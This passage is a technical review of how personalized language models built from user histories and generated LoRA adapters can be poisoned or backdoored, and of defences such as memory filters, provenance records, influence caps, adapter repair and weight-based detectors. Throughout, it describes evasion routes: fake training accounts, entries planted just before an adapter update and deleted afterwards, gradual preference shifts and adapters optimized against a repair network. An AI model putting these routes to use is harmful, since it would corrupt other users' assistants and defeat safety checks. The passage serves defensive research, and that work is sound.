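A large service is harder to poison if an attack depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. If a company trained its generator on a million users, poisoning 0.5 percent would take 5,000 accounts, but an attack that needed a fixed number might work with a few hundred. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. But in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, 2,000 poisoned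 examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 with 6,000, which suggests that the share mattered.

Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that both the number and the proportion of poisoned examples can matter. Their backdoor needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and it weakened when training batches contained fewer than one on average. With 500 fake users in a million and batches of 64, only about one batch in 30 would contain a fake user.

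An attacker's fake accounts must be among the users whose data trains the generator, and one very active account may not be enough. Augenstein and colleagues draw a group of users at each training step and generate one adapter per user, so writing more entries wouldn't give an account more influence over the training. A company could make poisoning harder by training only on long-standing or verified accounts. This might not reduce performance much, since Profile-to-PEFT performed about as well with 20 percent of the available training users as with all of them.

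Choosing training users for variety could help an attacker, however. Profile-to-PEFT did better on unfamiliar users when its training users came from 50 clusters of similar profiles instead of 10. If a company with a million users drew equally from 50 clusters, 1,000 fake users similar enough to form their own cluster would supply 2 percent of the training data despite being 0.1 percent of all users.

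None of these limits would apply to someone who trained a generator and published it for others to download. That person could choose all the training data and design the network that produced every adapter for another company's users.

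## Checking histories before they become parameters

A company could check each user's history before the generator reads it. This is difficult mainly because a real change in preferences can look like a planted one. Suppose an assistant has learned that an engineer likes detailed technical answers, and six weeks later it reads a sentence asking for short summaries with no code. The engineer may have become a manager, may want brevity only for daily meetings, or may have been sarcastic about a long answer. The sentence could also come from an attacker's document.

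Simple defences look at when the user last confirmed the old preference and where the new statement came from. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), who give this example in *CAPTURE*, prove that any rule using only these two clues must make a certain number of mistakes:

share of planted changes accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − d.

Here d, the total variation distance, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the two clues differ between genuine and planted changes. In a test with 480 matched pairs, d was about 0.34, so the two error rates of any filter using only these clues had to add up to at least 66 percent. A filter that trusted only the user's own messages accepted 20.8 percent of the planted changes and rejected 45.6 percent of the genuine ones. The error rates of a classifier that used the whole history added up to only about 33 percent.

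### How CAPTURE works

CAPTURE is a memory system for assistants that put stored preferences in the prompt. When a message, document or tool result arrives, a small language model records any preference the input implies, along with its source, how long it will probably last and whether it applies everywhere or only in one setting. About seven in ten inputs contain no preference, so the model also learns to record nothing.

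A second network, the authenticity gate, compares the new claim with what it has learned from the user's history. It can keep the old belief, replace it, limit it to a particular setting, add a new one, quarantine the claim or ask the user. It asks when its uncertainty about which action to take is high, in at most about one in twelve interactions.

Accepted claims go into a ledger of hypotheses about the user, which has separate layers for stable traits, preferences tied to a setting, and temporary goals. Confidence fades at a different rate in each layer. At the basic rates, a stable trait keeps 91 percent of its original confidence after nine days without confirmation, a preference tied to a setting keeps 41 percent, and a temporary goal keeps 1 percent. Overwriting a stable trait takes at least two confident statements from the user in different sessions, or three in the same session.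 Quarantined claims can't affect answers, and the system drops them after 14 days if nothing supports them.

CAPTURE generates eight candidate answers to each request and scores each for usefulness to the user and for risk. It discards any candidate with a risk above 0.35, however useful, and refuses if none remains. The risk score comes from a separate classifier that has no access to the ledger, and nothing a user or attacker writes can change the limit. Removing this limit raised attack success from 8 to 23 percent on requests where the user's wishes conflicted with safety.

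The same limit could protect a generated variant if the classifier ran as a separate model without the adapter. It would catch dangerous instructions but probably not a biased product recommendation. The rest of CAPTURE only decides what to remember, and Hossain and colleagues say it doesn't address weight poisoning.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Hossain and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,400 simulated episodes, each with 12 to 20 turns, and held out 480 for testing. Some episodes contain genuine changes of preference, some contain sarcasm or typos, and others contain planted claims.

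| Method | Attacks that changed an answer | Genuine changes followed | Harmless remarks stored as changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval that favours recent entries | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Full history | 42.6% | 73.4% | 31.5% |
| Fixed summary | 40.5% | 62.8% | 25.4% |
| New claims replace old ones | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| User's own messages only | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Transformer trained on the same labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
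| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from training on labelled examples, since an ordinary transformer with the same training performed nearly as well as CAPTURE. The first column also understates the risk for a generator. CAPTURE let 18.8 percent of planted claims into the memory it can retrieve from, and a generator that read the whole memory would see them all.

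An attacker who had CAPTURE's published weights and chose among 32 paraphrases of each claim succeeded 24.7 percent of the time. Attacks succeeded about as often, 22.1 percent of the time, against the filter that trusted only the user's messages. About a fifth of the attacks that beat CAPTURE in the main test worked by repeating a small shift over many turns, which looks like a gradual change of taste, and Hossain and colleagues don't claim to have solved this.

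The researchers also tested the system on more natural data, though they again wrote the attacks themselves. Forty people used an assistant for two to three weeks, and the researchers later planted claims in copies of the users' histories. Attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time against CAPTURE and 15 percent against the simple filter.

### Undoing risky changes with StateGuard

Xu and colleagues designed StateGuard for the agents in their state-poisoning benchmark. After each interaction, it compares the agent's stored files with the earlier versions and sends each changed passage to another language model for auditing. If that model flags the change as dangerous, StateGuard restores the old text. The most effective version uses a majority vote of three models, which are instructed to look for changes that weaken permission requirements, widen tool use or reduce supervision.

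| Agent's model | Harm Score before | Harm Score after | Harmless changes undone | Risky changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.42 | 0.06 | 59% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.53 | 0.05 | 59% | 4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.42 | 0.14 | 49% | 5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 4.35 | 0.03 | 61% | 4% |

The audit costs less than $0.004 per conversation, but StateGuard undoes about half or more of the harmless changes. The Harm Score doesn't measure this, since a defence that undid every change would lower it to zero. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of rejecting them.

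Accuracy tests may not reveal how much useful memory a filter removes. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four memory defences on ordinary conversations and found that they caused no detectable loss of accuracy and used at most 4.5 percent more tokens. However, one filter withheld at least one memory on 14.9 percent of questions, and an audit found a good reason for only 2 of 50 sampled removals. If a filter wrongly removed an entry before a generator read the history, the mistake could affect every later answer.

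More fundamentally, filters that read one entry at a time can miss attacks whose entries look harmless on their own. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a filter that caught 83 percent of prompt injections hidden in outside content but none of 360 plainly worded false memories, which contained no instructions for it to detect. The false memories made up only 1.2 percent of the stored memories but lowered the assistant's accuracy from 85 to 30 percent. The biography of a dictator told through harmless details would be even harder to catch, because each entry could also be true. A company would have to check what the whole history suggests about the user, which StateGuard's three criteria don't cover.

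### Recording where entries came from

Provenance is a record of where an entry came from, such as the user, a document or a website. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) measured how much it helps by running six current models as office assistants and planting 150 items in the documents each one read. Without a defence, the planted items later caused a wrong action 2 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the model.

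Showing the model a label that marked entries as untrusted reduced this to 0 or 1 percent for four models, but only to 15 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. When the software enforced the labels, no attack succeeded on five of the models. About 5 percent succeeded on Llama, all because a simulated user approved them. Even without an attacker, the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user fell to 86 percent under enforcement, because the user had to confirm or supply each outside fact once.

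This kind of enforcement depends on knowing which memory an assistant is about to use. An adapter combines all the entries into one set of weights, so the software can't tell which entry led to an answer. A generator also can't be expected to follow a label in the text unless it was trained to. The service would therefore have to enforce provenance before it generates the adapter, by leaving out untrusted entries or reducing their influence.

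Summaries can also erase the record of where information came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that reads a malicious web page and saves a note in its own words. Weeks later, the note looks like the agent's own memory. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses this by relying on the platform's own records of the source, whatever the summary says. For Profile-to-PEFT, this would mean summarizing trusted and untrusted entries separately, since a single summary would mix them.

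Records that show only how text arrived can mislead, even when they are accurate. When users pasted passages from an attacker's document into their own messages, the attack succeeded 43.6 percent of the time against the filter that trusted users' messages and 17.5 percent of the time against CAPTURE.

### Limiting the influence of one source

Instead of excluding outside entries, a service could give them less weight, but a simple trust bonus can easily be too weak or too strong. The memory system that Karunanidhi tested ranks entries partly by

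0.60 × similarity to the question + 0.15 × trust.

Trusted entries score 0.7 higher on trust than untrusted ones. With weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, that advantage offsets a similarity gap of 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories gained 0.32 in similarity by copying the wording of the question, so the trust advantage had almost no effect. Changing the weights to 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity increased the gap it could offset to 0.54. This helped against the attack, but it also shut out legitimate information from untrusted sources. When the correct answers came from those sources and nobody was attacking, accuracy fell from 85.8 to 4.2 percent. Karunanidhi recommends limiting the share of retrieved text that untrusted sources can fill, but hasn't tested this.

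Suppose a generator averages 100 separately encoded entries, 10 of them from one outside website. With equal weights, the website supplies 10 percent of the average. If the service limits each outside source to 2 percent, each of the ten entries gets 0.2 percent, and the other 90 get about 1.09 percent each. If every entry's vector has length 1, two vectors can differ by at most 2, so changing the website's entries can move the average by at most 0.02 × 2 = 0.04, compared with 0.2 without the cap. Posting more entries doesn't get around the cap. If the website supplied 110 of 200 entries, it would have 55 percent of the weight without the cap and 2 percent with it.

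An attacker could get around the cap by using five websites with two entries each. Each site would stay within the 2 percent cap, but together they would again supply 10 percent. So the service would also need a cap on all outside sources combined.

Caps also slow honest personalization. If the only evidence of a user's new job is a series of emails from the employer, those emails stay at 2 percent however many arrive. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar tradeoff in a simulated memory where no statement is trusted more than its source. Fifty false statements from a low-trust source failed to overturn a belief supported by four trusted statements. But when the low-trust source was right, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent on average. The attack also succeeded every time if a trusted tool repeated the false statements and the system credited them to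 the tool.

Nobody appears to have tested a cap on a LoRA generator, and not every published design has an obvious way to apply one. Profile-to-PEFT has only two slots, so it can't give a retrieved entry 2 percent of the weight. With Doc-to-LoRA, a service could put outside text in its own chunk and shrink the resulting update. A cap also doesn't limit how strongly the generator reacts to its input.

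### Keeping the profile abstract

Summarizing the history gave little protection in Hossain and colleagues' tests, even though a summary leaves out most of the attacker's exact words. Attacks succeeded 40.5 percent of the time with a fixed summary and 42.6 percent with the full history, and the summary made the assistant slower to follow genuine changes. In PS-Bench, fairly abstract memories usually did less harm, but adding a profile increased harm.

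A stricter option is to replace free text with a form. Five fields, such as preferred length or level of detail, with four choices each would allow only 1,024 profiles. At Profile-to-PEFT's speed, a developer could generate a model variant for every profile in about ten minutes, then test them all before release. Personalization would be much cruder, and the system would have to stop adding retrieved entries to the profile.

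### Attackers with their own accounts

Provenance labels don't protect against users who attack their own variants, because the labels correctly identify those users as the source of the entries. They can repeat a claim until CAPTURE accepts it and approve any change that needs their confirmation under StateGuard. Caps on outside sources don't apply to them. A fixed limit on risky answers still works against these users, as does a form with no unsafe settings.

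Someone who poisons the generator's training through fake accounts can also write accurately labeled entries that look ordinary, as AlignPoison's fake histories did. Limiting each account's influence doesn't stop an attacker who opens more accounts.

If participants send model updates instead of text, the server can limit the size of each update. *Fairis* (2026), a defence for collaborative training, shrinks any update longer than C to length C. A participant with weight ω can then contribute at most ωC, which is 0.04 for a weight of 0.01 and a limit of 4. The limit also shortened 9 to 31 percent of honest updates. It applies separately to each participant in each round, so an attacker can still push in the same direction every round, as the clients in HNTroj did.

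### After deleting a bad entry

Deleting an entry from a prompt-based memory keeps it out of later prompts, unless a summary has copied it. But if the service has already used the entry to generate an adapter, the entry's effect lasts until the service regenerates the adapter and replaces every stored copy, including any on the user's phone. If the service updates adapters once a week, an attacker could plant an entry just before the update and delete it just afterwards. The personalized model would then stay unsafe for a week, even though the history looked clean.

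Expiry dates have the same problem. The confidence CAPTURE assigns to a temporary goal falls almost to zero within nine days, but an adapter made on the first day would keep the goal at its original strength.

To repair the damage, the service has to know what each entry influenced. After Motwani withdrew every malicious document at the end of the test, 67 to 93 percent of the planted items that the models had saved were still in memory when their sources weren't recorded, compared with none when they were. Motwani didn't measure how many honest memories were also removed. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) goes further by signing each entry and recording which earlier entries influenced each new memory. A service could extend this record to adapters by listing the entries and summaries used to train each version.

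If one malicious website had put a bad entry in 10,000 user histories, a generator such as Profile-to-PEFT could make new adapters for all of them in about 95 minutes, while OPPU would need about 57 hours of training. The company would first have to rewrite any summary that included the bad entry, or the new adapter would contain the same influence. If it had also trained the generator on those histories, it would have to retrain the generator too.

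## Limiting and testing the generated parameters

A crafted history that gets past the filters still has to go through the generator. The developer controls that network, the adapters it produces and the base model they attach to. Defences at these points don't have to recognize an attack in the text, so they could also work against users who attack their own variants.

### Training the generator on crafted histories

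Profile-to-PEFT learns only to predict what users write. A developer could add a safety term, so that training minimizes the average of

Loss( Ψ ⊕ Gen_θ(p), F ) + λ × max over p′ of Harm( Ψ ⊕ Gen_θ(p′) ).

Here p′ is an altered version of the profile p, and Harm measures the probability the variant assigns to harmful answers to a set of dangerous requests. The weight λ sets the balance between safety and personalization. For each batch of users, training would search for the altered profiles with the highest Harm, then adjust θ so that those profiles produce safer adapters. Even without the search, penalizing Harm on real profiles would push the generator toward preserving refusals.

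Nobody appears to have trained a LoRA generator for a language model this way. The closest work is *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (2024), in which a hypernetwork generates adapters for image models, one for each of several adversarial training methods. Each adapter did better than a model trained with that method alone. The paper's approach doesn't involve crafted histories.

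The search would make training much slower. If it added ten search steps to each training step, and each took as long as an ordinary training step, Profile-to-PEFT's training time would rise from seven and a half hours to more than 80. An attacker who searched for longer, or in a different way, might still find a history that training had not covered.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) aims for a guarantee instead. It considers few-shot learners and an attacker who knows the model and the data and can change up to T examples in any way. A personalization service could get a similar guarantee by voting. For example, it could split a history into ten parts, generate an adapter from each, and answer a request only if at least six of the ten model variants would answer it. Three planted entries can affect at most three variants, so the attack fails unless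 at least three of the others would have complied anyway. However, the service would have to run all ten variants for each request, and each variant would be based on only a tenth of the history. Voting also doesn't protect against users who write their whole history themselves.

### Keeping adapters in a safe region

A developer can also restrict which adapters are possible. Polly (2026), in *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express*, collected 196 public LoRA adapters for Flan-T5-Large, a small language model, and allowed new adapters only within the space that these span. In simplified form, a new adapter is

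W = W̄ + c₁D₁ + c₂D₂ + … + c₁₂₈D₁₂₈,

where W̄ is a typical adapter from the pool and the D matrices are directions in which its members differ. Fine-tuning can change only the 128 coordinates.

On clean classification data, the restricted version worked as well as ordinary LoRA. When Polly inverted labels in the training data, ordinary LoRA got 3 to 26 percent of answers right, while the restricted version got 62 to 96 percent right on tasks the pool covered. The restricted version also couldn't fit corrupted data. Its training loss was about 120 times higher than on clean data, which would alert a developer.

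Polly then tested an attacker who planted a backdoor while staying within the restricted space. The attack succeeded 8 percent of the time when its target behaviour was unlike anything in the pool, compared with 100 percent for ordinary LoRA. It succeeded 85 percent of the time on another task, where the target matched a common behaviour in the pool. An attack on refusal could be closer to the second case, because a pool of helpful adapters contains many examples of doing what the user asks. Polly also notes that an unusual combination of legitimate adapters could still be harmful, and that unrestricted fine-tuning works better on tasks the pool covers poorly.

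A generator could output the 128 coordinates instead of a whole adapter. This would resemble Google's system for phones, except that the matrices would come from vetted adapters and stay fixed while the generator trained, so poisoned training data couldn't corrupt them. A limit on each coordinate would prevent extreme combinations. But the service could no longer use the training loss as a warning, because a generator doesn't train on the history it receives.

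Another approach is to block changes that affect how the model handles harmful requests. Suppose a developer records the activations x that harmful requests produce and requires BAx = 0 for all of them. The adapted layer then outputs W₀x + BAx = W₀x, the same as the original layer. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span these activations, replacing A with A(I − UUᵀ) meets the requirement for any adapter, including a generated one. The guarantee covers only activations within that span, and a new jailbreak could produce others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, combine a null space, the set of directions that a condition like BAx = 0 leaves free, with a separate subspace for safety-sensitive parts of the model.

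Restrictions of this kind seem to work better against accidental loss of safety than against deliberate attacks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of SaLoRA, which keeps an adapter's changes away from a safety subspace. After fine-tuning on harmless data, a small Llama model refused 99 percent of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95 percent with ordinary LoRA. When 5 percent of the training examples were openly harmful, the attack success rate was 84 to 88 percent with SaLoRA and 94 to 96 percent with ordinary LoRA.

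One reason may be that no single subspace captures safety for every adapter. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained two adapters for each of eight professional subjects, one with refusal examples and one without. The difference between the two adapters shows what safety training changed. These differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.028 across subjects, so the change that made an adapter safe in one subject, such as medicine, generally had almost nothing in common with the change needed in another, such as law.

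### Could uncertainty flag an odd history?

A hypernetwork can output a distribution over updates instead of a single adapter, for example by giving a mean c and a variance σ² for each coordinate. If unfamiliar histories produced large variances, the service could use less of the update. A natural rule is to replace c with

c × τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the usual variation between users, and zero stands for the average adapter. When σ² equals τ², the service applies half of the personal change. When σ² is nine times τ², it applies a tenth.

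However, the network learns to estimate uncertainty only on histories like those in its training data, so it may assign low variance to the wrong parameters when a history is unusual. An attacker with access to the weights could also search for a history that produces both a harmful adapter and a low variance. The inference networks that Gloeckler and colleagues attacked output distributions, and small changes to a recording still shifted them substantially.

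A check based on uncertainty would also flag honest users with unusual tastes. If a service with a million users rejected the 1 percent of histories with the highest variance, 10,000 people would lose their personalization at each update. Nobody appears to have tested uncertainty as a defence against crafted histories, but it might help in deciding which variants to test first.

### Hardening the base model

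Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, train a model to stay safe even when someone attaches a harmful adapter. They use a hypernetwork as the attacker. It reads the model's activations on a harmful request and generates a LoRA adapter meant to make the model comply. Training alternates between the two sides:

1. The hypernetwork learns to generate adapters that make the current model prefer harmful answers.
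2. The model, which has trainable LoRA weights of its own, learns to prefer safe answers with the harmful adapter attached.
3. The model also trains on ordinary tasks with the harmful adapter removed, to preserve its abilities.

Generating an adapter at every step is much faster than fine-tuning a model on harmful data each time, so the defender can be trained against many attacks. In tests with 52 attacks, including jailbreaks and direct changes to the weights, AntiDote was up to 27.4 percent more robust than earlier methods and reduced general ability by less than 0.5 percent.

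Sanyal and colleagues also fine-tuned ten protected models on data that was 20 percent harmful. The table gives the share of unsafe answers afterwards for four of them. Booster is the best of the earlier defences they tested.

| Model | No special protection | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.7% | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
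| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2% | 13.5% | 9.8% |

AntiDote did slightly worse than competing methods on prompts that framed a harmful request as hypothetical or surrounded it with harmless instructions. Sanyal and colleagues think such prompts make the model's activations look normal.

This defence comes closest of the base-model defences to addressing crafted histories, because its simulated attacker is also a LoRA generator. But unlike a personalization generator, which reads a user's history and is trained to be useful, the simulated attacker reads activations from a harmful request and is trained freely to do damage. A company could replace the simulated attacker with its own generator and a search over histories, so that the base model would train against adapters it might receive in use.

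Results for hardened models depend heavily on how the attacker trains. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which presents the defence PATCHER, found that earlier defences can do worse than ordinary fine-tuning. In one test, the attacker trained on harmless data and then on harmful data. The average attack success rate was 44.5 percent for a model with only ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 63.5 percent for the defence Booster and 87.7 percent for the defence TAR. PATCHER had the lowest rate, 30.8 percent.

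PATCHER has a similar weakness. A rank-32 LoRA attack against it had a success rate of 0.7 percent at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 61 percent at 0.00005. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, so PATCHER seems to resist small changes better than large ones. This is worrying for personalization because some generators produce much larger adapters than fine-tuning does.

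### Repairing an adapter after generation

Compliance2LoRA could supply a second adapter to restore safety. The service would generate a personal adapter from the history and a safety adapter from its own written policies, then add both:

h = W₀x + B_user A_user x + B_safe A_safe x.

Pathmanathan and Huang found that their 7-billion-parameter model gave safe responses 4 percentage points more often with the safety adapter than with the policies in its prompt. Responses also took an average of 577 tokens instead of 2,082. But Pathmanathan and Huang didn't attach a personal adapter at the same time. A personal adapter changes the activations that the safety adapter acts on, so the two could interfere. This is a concern because joined adapters lost most of their accuracy in the earlier experiments.

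*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) adds a small, separate safety network to the changed model without altering the model itself. The method first runs the model on a small set of calibration prompts and averages its activations at each layer. A hypernetwork converts these averages into the safety network's weights. For each new request, the safety network reads the model's activations and gives a danger score from 0 to 1. Requests that score above a threshold get a refusal, and the others go to the model as usual.

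The researchers fine-tuned two base models on 22 ordinary datasets. They trained the hypernetwork on 18 and tested it on the remaining four, repeating this with three different splits. HyperSafe reduced harmful responses from 19–31 percent to below 1 percent on every held-out model, and average task accuracy stayed within 1 percent of the fine-tuned models'.

All these models had lost safety through ordinary fine-tuning rather than an attack. A crafted history might produce a variant that looks normal on the calibration prompts but behaves differently on others. HyperSafe also checks only the request, so it wouldn't stop a biased product recommendation given in answer to a harmless question.

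The side network is large for a personal add-on. It adds 3 to 4 percent to a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is at least 210 million more parameters. That is about 50 times the size of one user's private adapter for Llama-2-7B. A company would probably have to generate the side network when needed or share one among many users.

Arazzi and colleagues repair the adapter itself. Their system, NeWTral (Neural Weight Translation), learns from the pairs described above to convert an adapter without refusal training into its safer counterpart. It can then convert a new adapter in a single pass, without any training data. It combines one translator that makes small corrections and preserves most of what the adapter has learned with another that makes large corrections and usually removes more harmful behaviour. A third network sets how much of each to use for each matrix.

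On seven base models, the combination lowered the average attack success rate from about 70 to 13 percent and kept about 88 percent of the adapters' knowledge, as measured by the similarity of their answers to harmless questions. These models had no safety training, so the results may not carry over directly to an assistant that already refuses harmful requests.

The results were weaker on 14 adapters that the team downloaded from Hugging Face. Coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2 to 34.9 percent on average, though two of the 14 adapters didn't improve. Harmful answers from an adapter that gave risky financial advice fell from 63 to 16 percent, and those from an adapter made to remove refusals fell from 80 to 42 percent.

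When used alone, the stronger translator made adapters safer partly by making them all alike. After translation, adapters for different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.909, compared with 0.085 for adapters that received real safety training. In a personalization system, the same effect would give every user nearly the same variant. High similarity alone wouldn't prove this had happened, because some generators' adapters are already very similar, so the company would have to check whether the repaired variants still fit their users.

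NeWTral also fails against an attacker who has a copy of it. Arazzi and colleagues optimized an adapter so that the translator would turn it back into the unsafe version. The repaired adapter then answered 85 percent of harmful questions, compared with 2.5 percent without this optimization. An attacker who can only write a user history would find this harder, because the history would have to make the generator produce the right adapter. A company could also keep its translator secret.

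*LoRA-Patch* makes a smaller correction by steering a suspect adapter towards the base model's refusal direction. It reduced attack success on three types of adapter, using the same settings for each, and largely preserved accuracy on mathematics problems.

A repair may stop unsafe behaviour without removing its cause. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examines whether defences that project out part of an adapter remove a backdoor or only stop its trigger from activating it. The paper also argues that a backdoor planted through LoRA training lies entirely within the adapter. If so, a service that doubts a repair can delete the adapter and return the user to the base model. However, a poisoned generator could produce an adapter with the same problem at the next update.

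### Detecting unsafe adapters

Inspecting weights takes much less computation than running a model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) calculates five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer, then gives the 20 numbers to a simple classifier. Several of the statistics use singular values, which measure the strength of an update's independent directions. If the singular values are 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, one direction has 60 percent of the total, compared with 20 percent if all five were equal. Backdoored adapters tended to be more concentrated, perhaps because a simple link between a trigger and a response needs few directions.

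The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three model families and tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters. The detectors made no mistakes. But a detector with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6 percent would have a 5 percent chance of making no errors on 50 clean adapters. On a service with a million users, that rate would produce almost 60,000 false alarms.

Other detectors did much worse on adapters that differed from those used to build the detectors. The next table uses AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

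| Detector | Original test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the size of weight updates | 1.00 | 0.65 on a larger base model |
| Responses to a set of test phrases | 1.00 | About 0.92 when no phrase resembled the trigger |
| Strengths and directions of updates | 1.00 | 0.00 on adapters built from steering vectors |

The first two detectors come from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. On the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the amount of poisoned data did. The weight detector's threshold also depended on the adapter's rank, so a threshold set for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The test-phrase detector worked on other models without adjustment. Even when its phrases didn't resemble the trigger, it caught 83 to 87 percent of poisoned adapters with no false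 alarms.

The third detector comes from *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026), which examined 38 adapters. Among the 24 that didn't come from steering vectors, the detector's score correlated at 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests. But it rated every adapter built from a steering vector as healthier than every adapter trained towards bad behaviour. The steering adapters weren't practical attacks, since they stopped the model from producing coherent text. The failure still matters because, like the adapters that a generator makes for new users, they were calculated directly instead of trained by gradient descent.

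A company would therefore need to build a detector from its own generator's adapters. This could be easier in one respect, because a generator doesn't start from a new random point for each user. But the company would also need examples of unsafe adapters from that generator, and it could get them only by finding histories that produce them. An attacker might then find a different kind of history. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector.

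Behavioural tests may be better at detecting the effects of crafted histories than at detecting backdoors. To find a backdoor in a downloaded adapter, a tester has to guess a trigger that will appear in a later prompt. But if a crafted history has weakened a variant's refusals in general, the tester should be able to detect this with ordinary harmful requests.

### What it would cost to test every variant

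If a service with a million users tests each user's new variant on 200 prompts at every update, it has to generate and judge 200 million answers each time. At two seconds per answer, generating them would take about 4,600 processor-days. The three public benchmarks that Aliev and colleagues used contain 1,550 harmful prompts, and running all of them on every variant would require 1.55 billion answers.

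Testing in two stages would reduce the number of answers needed. Suppose normal variants comply with 5 percent of harmful requests. The service could start with 20 prompts per user and continue to 200 only if a variant complied at least three times. About 7.5 percent of normal variants would need the full test, so the total would be about 34 million answers. The short test would catch nearly 99 percent of variants that complied 35 percent of the time, but it would miss about two-thirds of those that complied 10 percent of the time.

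The full test would also produce some false alarms by chance. If every variant had a true rate of 5 percent, about 2,700 in a million would comply with at least 20 of the 200 prompts and appear to have a rate of 10 percent or more. The service could retest those variants with new prompts. Testing a random sample of users would show whether the generator was generally safe, but a sample of 1,000 from a million would have only a 0.1 percent chance of including a particular victim.

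Profile-to-PEFT creates a further problem for testing because it retrieves different entries for different requests. An attacker could plant an entry that the system retrieves only when the victim asks about a certain medicine. If none of the test prompts mentioned that medicine, the system would never generate the unsafe adapter during testing.

A steering system with a few fixed vectors is much easier to test. If a history can set only five strengths, and the service allows only five levels for each, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible variants. Testing each variant with 200 prompts takes 625,000 answers, or about 14 processor-days under the same assumption. The company must run these tests only once for each version of the base model and vectors, however many users it has and however often their histories change.

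If the strengths can take any value, the grid leaves gaps. With levels of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a user's setting can be up to 0.5 away from the nearest tested level on each of the five strengths. If the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the combined change can be up to 0.5 × √5, or about 1.1, away from the nearest tested one. Rounding each user's strengths to the tested levels would close these gaps but make the settings somewhat less precise.

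Even a complete grid covers only the conditions under which the company ran it. In PERSONA, the strengths can change before every reply, so a long conversation could use a sequence of settings that the company had tested only separately. If the service also puts the history in the prompt, the same strengths could be safe for one user and unsafe for another. A grid of plain harmful requests would also miss variants that are unsafe only in combination with a jailbreak. In Li and colleagues' experiments, steering did most of its damage when combined with a jailbreak. The company would need separate tests for biased recommendations and insecure code.

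The number of variants also grows very quickly. Ten strengths at five levels each would give about 9.8 million variants, and testing them all would require almost 2 billion answers, roughly ten times as many as testing a million users individually. The 16 coefficients for just one matrix in Google's generator would give more than 150 billion combinations at five levels each. A developer would have to search those combinations for unsafe adapters, and failing to find any wouldn't prove there were none.
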